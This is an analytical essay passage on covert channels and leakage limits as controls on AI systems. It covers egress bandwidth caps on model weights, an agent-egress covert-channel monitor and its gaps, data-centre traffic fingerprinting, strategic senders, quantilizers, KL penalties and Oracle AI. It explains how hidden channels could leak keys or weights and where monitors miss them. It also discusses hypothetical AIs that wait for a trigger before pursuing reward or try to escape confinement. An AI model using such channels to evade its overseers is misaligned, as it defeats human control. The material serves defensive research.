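Delays work best on errors that occur when a shared resource runs out. Such errors are rare in ordinary work, so honest users rarely notice the delay, but a program that uses the errors to signal is delayed constantly. The guide recommends making delays adjustable because the same channel is faster on newer hardware.

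Designers can use Millen's equation to calculate how much a delay reduces a channel's capacity. Suppose a success and an error each take 0.1 seconds, so the channel carries 10 bits per second, and the designer adds ten seconds to every error. If the sender still used both signals equally often, the rate would fall to about 0.2 bits per second. The capacity is higher, at about 0.49 bits per second, because the sender can use the slow signal for only about one symbol in 30.

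Adding noise can sometimes limit a covert channel with negligible overhead. For example, many Unix systems number new processes in sequence, so a program that starts two processes can tell from their numbers whether another program started one in between. This channel can carry 10 to 500 bits per second, but assigning the numbers at random can reduce that to almost nothing.

In other cases noise makes the system much slower for honest users. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, analysed a database that makes an update only if every user with a copy agrees. A high-level user can signal to a low-level one by agreeing or refusing, and random refusals by other users obscure the signal. If there are 15 users and each refuses one time in ten, their model gives a capacity of about 0.15 bits per attempt, down from 1 bit without the refusals, but an honest update then takes nearly five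 attempts on average.

Auditing leaves the channel open but is meant to deter people from using it. The system logs the operations that could carry a signal, so that investigators can look for the sender and the receiver. The log cannot show what leaked, because the sender can encrypt it first. Many of the same operations occur in innocent work. The Orange Book required systems to be able to keep such logs, but did not require anyone to use them.

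Limits on individual channels can also miss their combined effect. Gligor warned that a sender can use several channels at once, and suggested adding up their rates to estimate the total. Twenty channels of 0.9 bits per second would each be acceptable under the Orange Book's guidance, but together they could carry 18 bits per second. The Orange Book did not ask manufacturers to consider the combined rate, but an operator with a leakage budget has to, because the budget covers leakage through all channels.

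### Short messages

Capacity measures a channel's long-run rate, so it can be a poor guide to the risk of leaking a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang demonstrated this with a channel whose capacity is zero. Its first bit takes one clock tick, the next takes two, the next four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate approaches zero as the message gets longer.

A channel with zero capacity can still leak a short secret. In one that Moskowitz and Kang described, each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before, so the first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks. If a tick lasts a millisecond, a four-digit PIN, which fits in 14 bits, takes 16 seconds to send, and a 64-bit key takes more than 500 million years. They also described a zero-capacity channel that can leak a 100-bit secret in its first tick and sends only noise afterwards.

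Moskowitz and Kang proposed that designers use a *small message criterion* alongside capacity. It states what leakage the operator will tolerate, based on the message's length in bits, the time it takes to get out, and the fidelity with which it arrives. For example, an operator might accept the leak of a 10-bit message if it takes at least a week but not if it takes a second. The operator can tighten the criterion when the data become more sensitive. Moskowitz and Kang did not suggest particular values and left the trade-off with performance to later work.

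*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise from those that are compromised only if information escapes at a high enough continuous rate. A server that holds an encryption key is an example of the first kind, and one that holds the weights of a large AI model is closer to the second.

### How long each secret lasts

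The table shows how long a channel running constantly at the limit would take to carry each of four secrets. The page of text has 3,000 characters at eight bits each, and the model's weights take up one terabyte.

| Limit | Four-digit PIN | 256-bit key | Page of text | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits per day | 7 days | 128 days | 33 years | 11 billion years |
| 0.1 bits per second | 2.2 minutes | 43 minutes | 2.8 days | 2.5 million years |
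| 1 bit per second | 13 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 6.7 hours | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | 0.13 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 4 minutes | 2,500 years |

All four limits protect the weights, including the rate that the Orange Book called high, but none protects the PIN for more than a week. Even Dalrymple's suggested limit of 2 bits a day protects a key for only about four months.

The 1993 guide makes the same comparison with the secrets of its time. It first considers a collection of 10,000 classified satellite images, each of about two million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would need more than an hour to leak 0.2 per cent of the collection, and investigators would probably notice it by then, so the guide accepts even this rate. It then considers a 64-bit key that users replace every eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak the key in less than 11 minutes,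 so the guide proposes a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which leaking the whole key takes more than eight hours.

That limit is too generous, because an attacker does not need the whole key. In eight hours, 57.6 of the 64 bits could leak, leaving fewer than 100 possibilities to try. After four hours, about 40 billion would remain, which a computer can search quickly.

The operator should compare the total number of bits that can leak during the key's life with the key's length. If the key has 256 bits and at most 57.6 bits can leak before it expires, an attacker's chance of guessing it in one try is at most 1 in 2¹⁹⁸. At 1 bit per second, the operator would need to replace the key about once a minute for similar protection. This works only if an expired key is useless. If the old key still unlocks recorded messages, an AI that remembers the key can continue leaking the rest of it.

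### Limits on outgoing data at AI companies

AI companies have started to use the size of their models as a defence. In 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with the release of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, its more than 100 security controls include preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold model weights.

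The cap applies to all outgoing network traffic from those environments, whether or not it carries a hidden message. Anthropic monitors how much traffic leaves, and its systems can block traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic aims to set the cap low enough that a thief would probably be caught before collecting all the weights, even after breaking into much of the company's network. Anthropic also found that, to impose the limits, it had to work out which data were leaving its systems and why.

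The announcement does not give the permitted rate, but for the theft of a terabyte to take at least 100 days, the total rate has to stay below about 930,000 bits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit key could still leave in less than a third of a millisecond. The cap is also hard to apply to a busy service, whose ordinary replies may need a much higher rate. The operator then has to limit how much hidden data each reply can hold, for instance by replay.

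In a 2026 risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic still listed bandwidth limits first among its notable controls for protecting weights. It claimed only that they make stealing several terabytes slower and easier to detect. Anthropic did not design its ASL-3 protections to stop state attackers with new intrusion methods, or employees with continuing access to systems that process the weights.

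Outsiders can also misuse a model without taking its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took any weights, and as far as is known the case did not involve a covert channel, but it shows why a company may need to protect a short key as carefully as a large file.

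### A monitor for agents' messages

A more selective approach caps only the part of the traffic that might be hidden. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) describes a program that checks every message an AI agent sends. Metere assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send, but not the computer that runs the program.

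The monitor first puts each message into canonical form, for instance by removing invisible characters and sorting the data fields. Further stages can standardise the wording and release messages at regular intervals. Another stage estimates how many hidden bits each message might still carry. For example, a block of n characters from a 64-character alphabet can carry at most 6n bits.

The monitor charges this estimate to an account called a leaky bucket, one for each destination. The bucket starts with a supply of permitted bits and refills at a fixed rate. When it is empty, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. If the bucket holds B bits and refills at r bits per second, the charged total over T seconds is at most

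B + rT.

The operator chooses the bucket's size and refill rate, and the size matters as much as the rate. If B is 256, a whole encryption key can leave at once, however slowly the bucket refills. Because each destination has its own bucket, a receiver who can watch ten destinations may collect ten times as much. The cap also depends on the estimates. Metere designed them to err on the high side, but a message hidden in an ordinary-looking choice between two plans might not be charged at all.

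To measure what remains, Metere built 15 programs that hide random bits in text, images, sound or the timing of messages, each with a matching decoder. Metere then calculated the mutual information between the hidden bits and the bits the decoder recovered. Calculating capacity from the decoder's accuracy would be simpler, but misleading for a closed channel. If a decoder guesses 48 per cent of a sample correctly by chance, the formula gives about 0.001 bits per use even though nothing got through.

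With every stage enforced, the measured capacity of all the text channels fell to zero. The default settings are weaker, because Metere wanted to avoid damaging legitimate messages. In the main text test, the defaults closed five of the nine content channels and left four fully open, although the monitor flagged every attempt. When a message would exceed the cap, the monitor by default records this but lets the message through.

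Image brightness is harder to control, because making every picture equally bright would ruin many of them. The monitor instead rounds each image's average brightness to one of eight levels, so brightness can carry at most 3 bits per image. Allowing only two levels reduces this to 1 bit. When the order of images in a batch has no meaning, sorting them by a fixed rule removes the choice of order, which could otherwise carry 4.6 bits in a batch of four.

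A measured value of zero shows that these decoders failed, but it does not bound what a different sender could achieve. Gray made the same objection to Digital's tests of fuzzy time. Metere designed both the attacks and the defence, and the main text test used only 20 trials per channel. Metere does not claim to have removed every leak, and notes that an agent can always convey one bit by deciding whether to send a message.

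### Recording all the traffic of a data centre

If countries agree to limit some uses of AI, inspectors will need a way to check what happens inside large data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves. A device on each outside connection computes a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. The inspectors receive only the hashes. They can later ask the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which checks that the data match the hashes and come from declared work.

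The operator might try to smuggle out the results of undeclared work in the traffic. The device therefore replaces unneeded details in the packet headers with standard or random values, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Both sides contribute to the random numbers, so neither can use them to signal. Optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, let each side check what the other's equipment sends. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in software but have not yet tested a physical version.

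Their estimates of what could still leak assume a data centre with 200,000 AI chips, all generating text at full speed:

| Channel | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | 19 bits per window, or about 1,900 bits per second | Fix the number and order of packets |
| Hidden data in the model's replies | 0.1 bits per token, or 40 million bits per second | Make the computation exactly repeatable |
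| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits per day | Look for unusual failure rates, or add false failures |

The figure for packets is the capacity before the remedy is applied. Afterwards, the operator can still signal by opening and closing connections, but Cankaya and colleagues don't give a capacity for this.

The estimate for failures assumes 96 a day, about the number that ordinary faults would cause. If a reply can break off after any of 8,000 tokens, each failure can carry about 13 bits. The operator can also send information by choosing which replies to interrupt. A receiver who could see every reply might learn nearly 4,000 bits a day, enough for fifteen 256-bit keys.

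The replies are by far the largest channel. The figure of 0.1 bits per token comes from the replay tests by Rinberg and colleagues. At 400 million tokens per second, it allows 40 million bits per second, which is 40 million times the Orange Book's limit of 1 bit per second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights could leak in just over two days.

For the theft to take a year, leakage would have to fall about 160-fold, to roughly 0.0006 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues think exact replay could bring it close to zero. They note that DeepSeek has released software that makes one of its large models give repeatable results, reportedly with little loss of speed. Faked failures could still leak information under exact replay. The device also does not limit hidden messages going into the data centre, because users can write whatever they like in their requests.

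## Whether a limit on bits is a limit on harm

A limit of 2 bits a day would keep most of a hospital's records private. If the hospital has 1,000 patients and each record holds 10,000 bits, leaking everything would take nearly 14,000 years. But one bit is enough to tell an outsider whether a particular patient has a particular disease, and that may be all the outsider wants to know.

### The strategic confinement problem

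In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Christian Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that designers too easily treat a limit on leakage as a limit on harm. The argument starts from Lampson's bill. Suppose the service calculates its bill with an old proprietary program that would cost too much to rewrite. The customer can neither run the program nor certify it, and can judge only whether a bill looks roughly right. Masking is then impossible, so the customer's only protection is that the leak cannot exceed the capacity of each bill multiplied by the number of bills. If the customer would accept any total from £950 to £1,050, to the penny, each bill can carry about 13 bits.

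An ordinary program has no reason to use those bits to send the most damaging facts. Schroeder de Witt therefore supposes that the service and its owner are strategic, meaning each can reason about its goals and how the other will interpret a message. The service might then send the customer's credit score. A score between 300 and 850 takes just over 9 bits, so it fits in a single bill. If the owner cares only whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, one bit is enough.

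The sender and receiver may not need to agree in advance which fact to send. If both know enough about the world, one fact may stand out, as Grand Central Station did when Schelling asked people where they would try to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place. At the hospital, naming one of 1,000 patients and one of 100 diseases takes about 17 bits, or nine days at 2 bits a day. If both parties expect the message to be about whether a famous patient has cancer, the sender can answer with one bit on the first day.

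In this example, shared expectations save only about a week. A sender and receiver who share only a code for patients and diseases could still do the damage in nine days. The more important assumption is that the sender picks the most harmful fact.

A limit on leakage does support a conclusion about harm, according to Schroeder de Witt, if the designer can also establish any one of three things:

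- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver share too little to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact they could settle on.

The first condition is hard to establish for a learned model, because nobody has a complete specification of its behaviour. The second is doubtful for models that learned from much the same text. The third is realistic when the harm is spread over many bits, as with the weights of a large model. It is much harder to meet for a single yes-or-no fact, especially a rare one. If one patient in 1,000 has a disease, the entropy of whether a given patient has it is only about 0.011 bits.

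Even the third condition is probably too weak as stated. Suppose a secret answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so its entropy is 1 bit, and the channel flips 11 per cent of signals. The channel's capacity is about half a bit, which meets the condition, yet the receiver learns the right answer 89 per cent of the time. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter and safer test, that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

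Schroeder de Witt also predicts that the problem will grow as AI systems improve. Better overseers can monitor outputs more closely and reduce capacity further, but neither restores the link between bits and harm, while better agents become more skilled at choosing what to send. The prediction concerns only the direction of change, and the note offers no measurements to support it. Schroeder de Witt suggests changing the agents' incentives and controlling what they know in common, but concedes that the tools for controlling common knowledge are far less developed than those for controlling access.

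### What the limit still guarantees

All of this is consistent with the limit on leakage. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) extends Smith's measure, the chance of guessing a secret in one try, to any aim an observer might have. It represents that aim by a gain function g(w, s), which gives the benefit of taking action w when the secret is s. The action might be guessing the whole secret, guessing one part of it, or refusing someone a loan.

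Before seeing any output, the observer takes the action with the highest average gain:

V_g(S) = max_w Σₛ P(s) g(w, s).

After seeing the output Y, the observer can choose a different action for each output, so the average becomes

V_g(S | Y) = Σᵧ max_w Σₛ P(s, y) g(w, s).

If gains are never negative, the argument that limits Smith's measure works here too, so with 2ᵏ possible outputs,

V_g(S | Y) ≤ 2ᵏ × V_g(S).

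The full theorem also covers noisy channels, with the channel's min-capacity in place of k. Alvim and colleagues (2014) call it the Miracle Theorem because one number limits every such gain, whatever the observer knew beforehand.

The theorem holds for all gain functions at once, so it covers a strategic sender too. Schroeder de Witt points out that earlier work measured leakage against a gain function that the analyst had specified, whereas strategic agents can choose their own. That is a fair objection to measuring leakage for one gain function, but it does not apply to the theorem. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) builds the same idea into its definition of *maximal leakage*, which is the greatest factor by which an output can raise the chance of guessing any function of the secret, including randomized functions.

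How much protection the factor gives depends on the starting chance:

| What the observer wants to guess | Chance beforehand | Limit after 1 bit | Limit after 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 128-bit key | 1 in 2¹²⁸ | 1 in 2¹²⁷ | 1 in 2¹¹⁸ |
| A four-digit PIN | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 10 |
| An evenly balanced yes-or-no fact | 1 in 2 | Certainty | Certainty |

Ten leaked bits barely improve the receiver's chance of guessing the key, but one bit is enough to reveal a yes-or-no fact. In the theorem's terms, Schroeder de Witt's strategic sender looks for a harmful fact that the receiver already has a good chance of guessing.

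Even for the same leak, the starting chance depends on what counts as success. In an example from the 2014 paper, a system stores random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals the password of one user, chosen at random. For an attacker who wants the whole collection, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. For an attacker who wants any one user's password, it rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024, so the leakage is 10 bits either way. Alvim and colleagues suggest looking at the difference as well as the ratio, but the difference can also mislead. They consider a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 far more significant than one from 0.4 to 0.7, though the difference is 0.3 in both cases.

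The condition that gains are never negative also matters in practice, because acting on a wrong guess often causes a loss. Suppose an insurer gains £100 by refusing a customer who has a rare disease and loses £1 by refusing a healthy one, and one customer in 1,000 has the disease. Without any leak, refusing everyone would lose about 90 pence per customer, so the insurer refuses nobody and gains nothing. With one leaked bit per customer, it can refuse only those with the disease and gain 10 pence per customer on average, which is not a multiple of its original gain of zero.

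A weaker guarantee survives if the observer can lose at most L. Adding L to every gain makes them all non-negative, so

V_g(S | Y) + L ≤ 2ᵏ × (V_g(S) + L).

For the insurer, L is £1, and the gain after one bit is at most £1 per customer. This limit is valid, though it is ten times the actual gain.

### Choosing from a safe source

An AI's output can also cause harm without revealing a secret. The factory's plan might pass the safety check and still ruin a machine in a way the specification does not cover. A similar calculation gives an upper limit on this risk, but it requires a source of plans the AI does not control.

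Suppose the factory's old planning software produces plans at random, and a fraction p of them would do harm that the gate misses. The operator draws 2ᵏ plans from the software and lets the AI pick one. At worst, the AI recognises every harmful plan and picks one whenever it can. The chance that at least one of the 2ᵏ plans is harmful is at most the sum of their separate chances, so

P(harm) ≤ 2ᵏ p.

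If each plan drawn has a one in a billion chance of being harmful and the AI chooses among 1,024 plans, or 10 bits, the chance of harm is at most about one in a million. At 20 bits it is at most about one in 1,000. At 30 bits the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. If the draws are independent, a list of that size has about a 66 per cent chance of containing a harmful plan.

The guarantee holds regardless of the AI's ability or goals, but it depends on who drew up the list. If an AI writes two plans and the operator chooses between them, the choice carries only one bit, but both plans may be harmful. Counting the accepted outputs is therefore enough to limit how much the AI can reveal, but not how much harm it can do.

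### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed a decision rule with the same kind of guarantee. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score may choose one its designers never imagined, such as causing a stock-market crash to make money. Taylor's *quantilizer* instead starts from a probability distribution γ over ordinary actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability under γ.

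The rule can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. So the expected amount of any harm the designers left out of the score is at most 1/q times what it would be under γ. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives this factor as 10 (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits) for an agent that picks from the top 10 per cent and 100 (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits) for one that picks from the top 1 per cent. An AI that picks one of 1,024 random plans has about as much freedom as a quantilizer that uses the top 0.1 per cent. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected score.

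MIRI lists several weaknesses of quantilizers. Their guarantee depends on how good γ is, and it offers little assurance if ordinary actions often turn out extremely well or extremely badly. They also behave poorly in repeated games.

Repeated choices can make the limit on harm much weaker. In the factory example, the AI might pick one of four drafts from the old software for each of the day's 100 plans. If harm can come only from a single bad plan, and p is again one in a billion, the chance of harm over the day is at most 100 × 4 × p, or about one in 2.5 million. But plans that are harmless alone might together wear out a machine. The AI can choose among 4¹⁰⁰ combinations of plans, so its chance of finding a harmful one is limited only to 4¹⁰⁰ times the old software's chance of producing one by accident. That bound is useful only if the old software's chance is well below one in 4¹⁰⁰. An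 operator who uses the smaller figure has to show that the plans do not interact.

### A limit on the average divergence

Developers of language models often use a different limit. They train the model to earn a high score while a penalty keeps its behaviour close to that of an earlier version, the base model. The training maximises

average score − β × D(P‖Q),

where P is the new model's distribution of outputs, Q is the base model's, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dalrymple wanted to keep the same divergence small for an AI that chooses among correct behaviours.

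This divergence is an average, which makes the guarantee much weaker. Let a be the AI's chance of a harmful output and p the chance under Q. Grouping all outputs into harmful and harmless cannot increase the divergence, so

D(P‖Q) ≥ a log₂(a/p) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − p)) ≥ a log₂(1/p) − 1.

The last step uses the fact that a yes-or-no event has at most 1 bit of entropy. Rearranging gives

a ≤ (D(P‖Q) + 1) / log₂(1/p).

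The bound now depends on the logarithm of the starting chance p, so making harm a thousand times rarer under Q adds only about 10 to the denominator. The table compares the two guarantees when p is one in a billion.

| Limit in bits | Chance of harm if the AI picks one of 2ᵏ draws | Chance of harm if only the average divergence is limited |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | At most 4 in a billion | At most 10% |
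| 10 | At most about 1 in a million | At most 37% |
| 20 | At most about 0.1% | At most 70% |
| 30 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The 37 per cent figure is nearly exact, because an AI can do harm 36.6 per cent of the time, behave just like the base model otherwise, and stay within the 10-bit limit.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of limit as a way to keep very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base model. That holds only when the limit is far below log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of harm under the base model, and even then harm can become much more likely than it was. With p at one in a billion, a limit of 0.01 bits allows a chance of harm of about one in 1,800, more than half a million times the original. The paper is right that other common measures can be worse. Total variation distance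 is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of outputs. A limit of 1 per cent on it allows the AI to do harm 1 per cent of the time, however small p is.

When a rare output has a huge score, an AI has a strong incentive to produce it more often, because doing so adds little divergence from the base model. Suppose an output has a probability of 2⁻³⁰ under the base model, and a scoring fault gives it a million points. An AI that produces it one time in 1,000 raises its average score by about 1,000 points, with a divergence of at most 0.03 bits. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a penalty on divergence does not fix scoring errors that are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows.

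### Where the safe source comes from

All of these guarantees require a source in which harm is rare, and harm may not be rare in a model trained to imitate trustworthy people. Cohen and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a small probability because it cannot rule the action out. An AI that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people, because it gives some probability to an action they never take.

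Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of what it has seen and gives shorter programs more weight. One explanation is that the people it imitates will continue as before. Another is that they will do so only until some event E that has never happened, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Past data cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both make the same predictions until E occurs.

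If the second program is 30 bits longer than the first, the imitator gives it at least 2⁻³⁰ (about a billionth) of the first program's weight. An AI whose divergence may reach 30 bits over its lifetime can therefore wait for E and then pursue reward by any means, even if no trusted person would do so. The same reasoning undermines the limit of 2ᵏp, because p is at least the weight the imitator gives to harmful behaviour.

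More training data barely helps. The simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex as the data grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Real models only approximate such an imitator. In an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model then close to the state of the art, the base model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and further training exploited this. Cohen and colleagues judged the result bad but not catastrophic. They propose a base model that requests human help when it is uncertain, which would avoid the problem in theory, but there is no practical version to test yet. For the factory, a fixed program whose plans engineers have studied for years may be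 a safer source than a model that imitates the engineers.

### AIs that only answer questions

Researchers earlier debated whether an AI that could only answer questions would be safe. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) called such a system an Oracle AI and examined ways of controlling it. It concluded that an Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, since its answers can influence the people who read them.

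In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed a worst case in which an Oracle of unlimited intelligence wants to escape and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. Their *low-bandwidth Oracle* can choose only from a fixed list of answers, in the extreme case "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the operator might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

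Suppose the list contains the companies on a stock exchange and the question is which share will do best next week. The Oracle earns

(n − r) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of companies and r is the rank that its choice achieves. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that the Oracle care only about the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are safe one at a time and dangerous together.

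Splitting an answer between Oracles can create the same danger. If messages of up to 5 bits are safe, an operator might ask one Oracle for the first half of a 10-bit answer and another for the second half. But the two halves may form one of 1,024 messages that nobody has judged safe. The operator can avoid this only by checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second, which is impossible when half an answer means nothing by itself.

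Publishing an answer can also make it true. In an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company would have made 6, a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 7.8, while a forecast of 10.5 is exactly right. An Oracle rewarded for accuracy would learn to forecast 10.5. An Oracle choosing from a list of shares could likewise name one that will rise because investors believe the Oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer does not change when an answer is published.

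Their other design, the *counterfactual Oracle*, removes the incentive to influence readers instead of limiting the bits. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process scores it against what happens. The Oracle earns a reward only in those cases, so an answer's effect on readers can't increase the reward. In the experiment, it learned to forecast 6, the profit if nobody reads the forecast. This design allows long answers, but only to questions that an automatic process can later score, and it works only if the reward is the Oracle's only objective.

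One bit can be enough to cause harm if people act on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke thought it highly unlikely that a bare "yes" or "no" would lead people to release an Oracle, but release is not the only possible harm. Suppose engineers ask whether a chemical plant is safe to restart, and a false "yes" would cause an explosion. One of the two possible answers is disastrous, so p is one half, k is 1 and the limit 2ᵏp is 1, which does not restrict a probability.

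Reducing the capacity further would mean not asking the question. The engineers can instead limit the consequences of the answer, which is the kind of safeguard Schroeder de Witt recommends where confinement cannot be guaranteed. If they first restart the plant at low pressure and check the instruments, a false "yes" may waste a day's work, although the answer still carries one bit.
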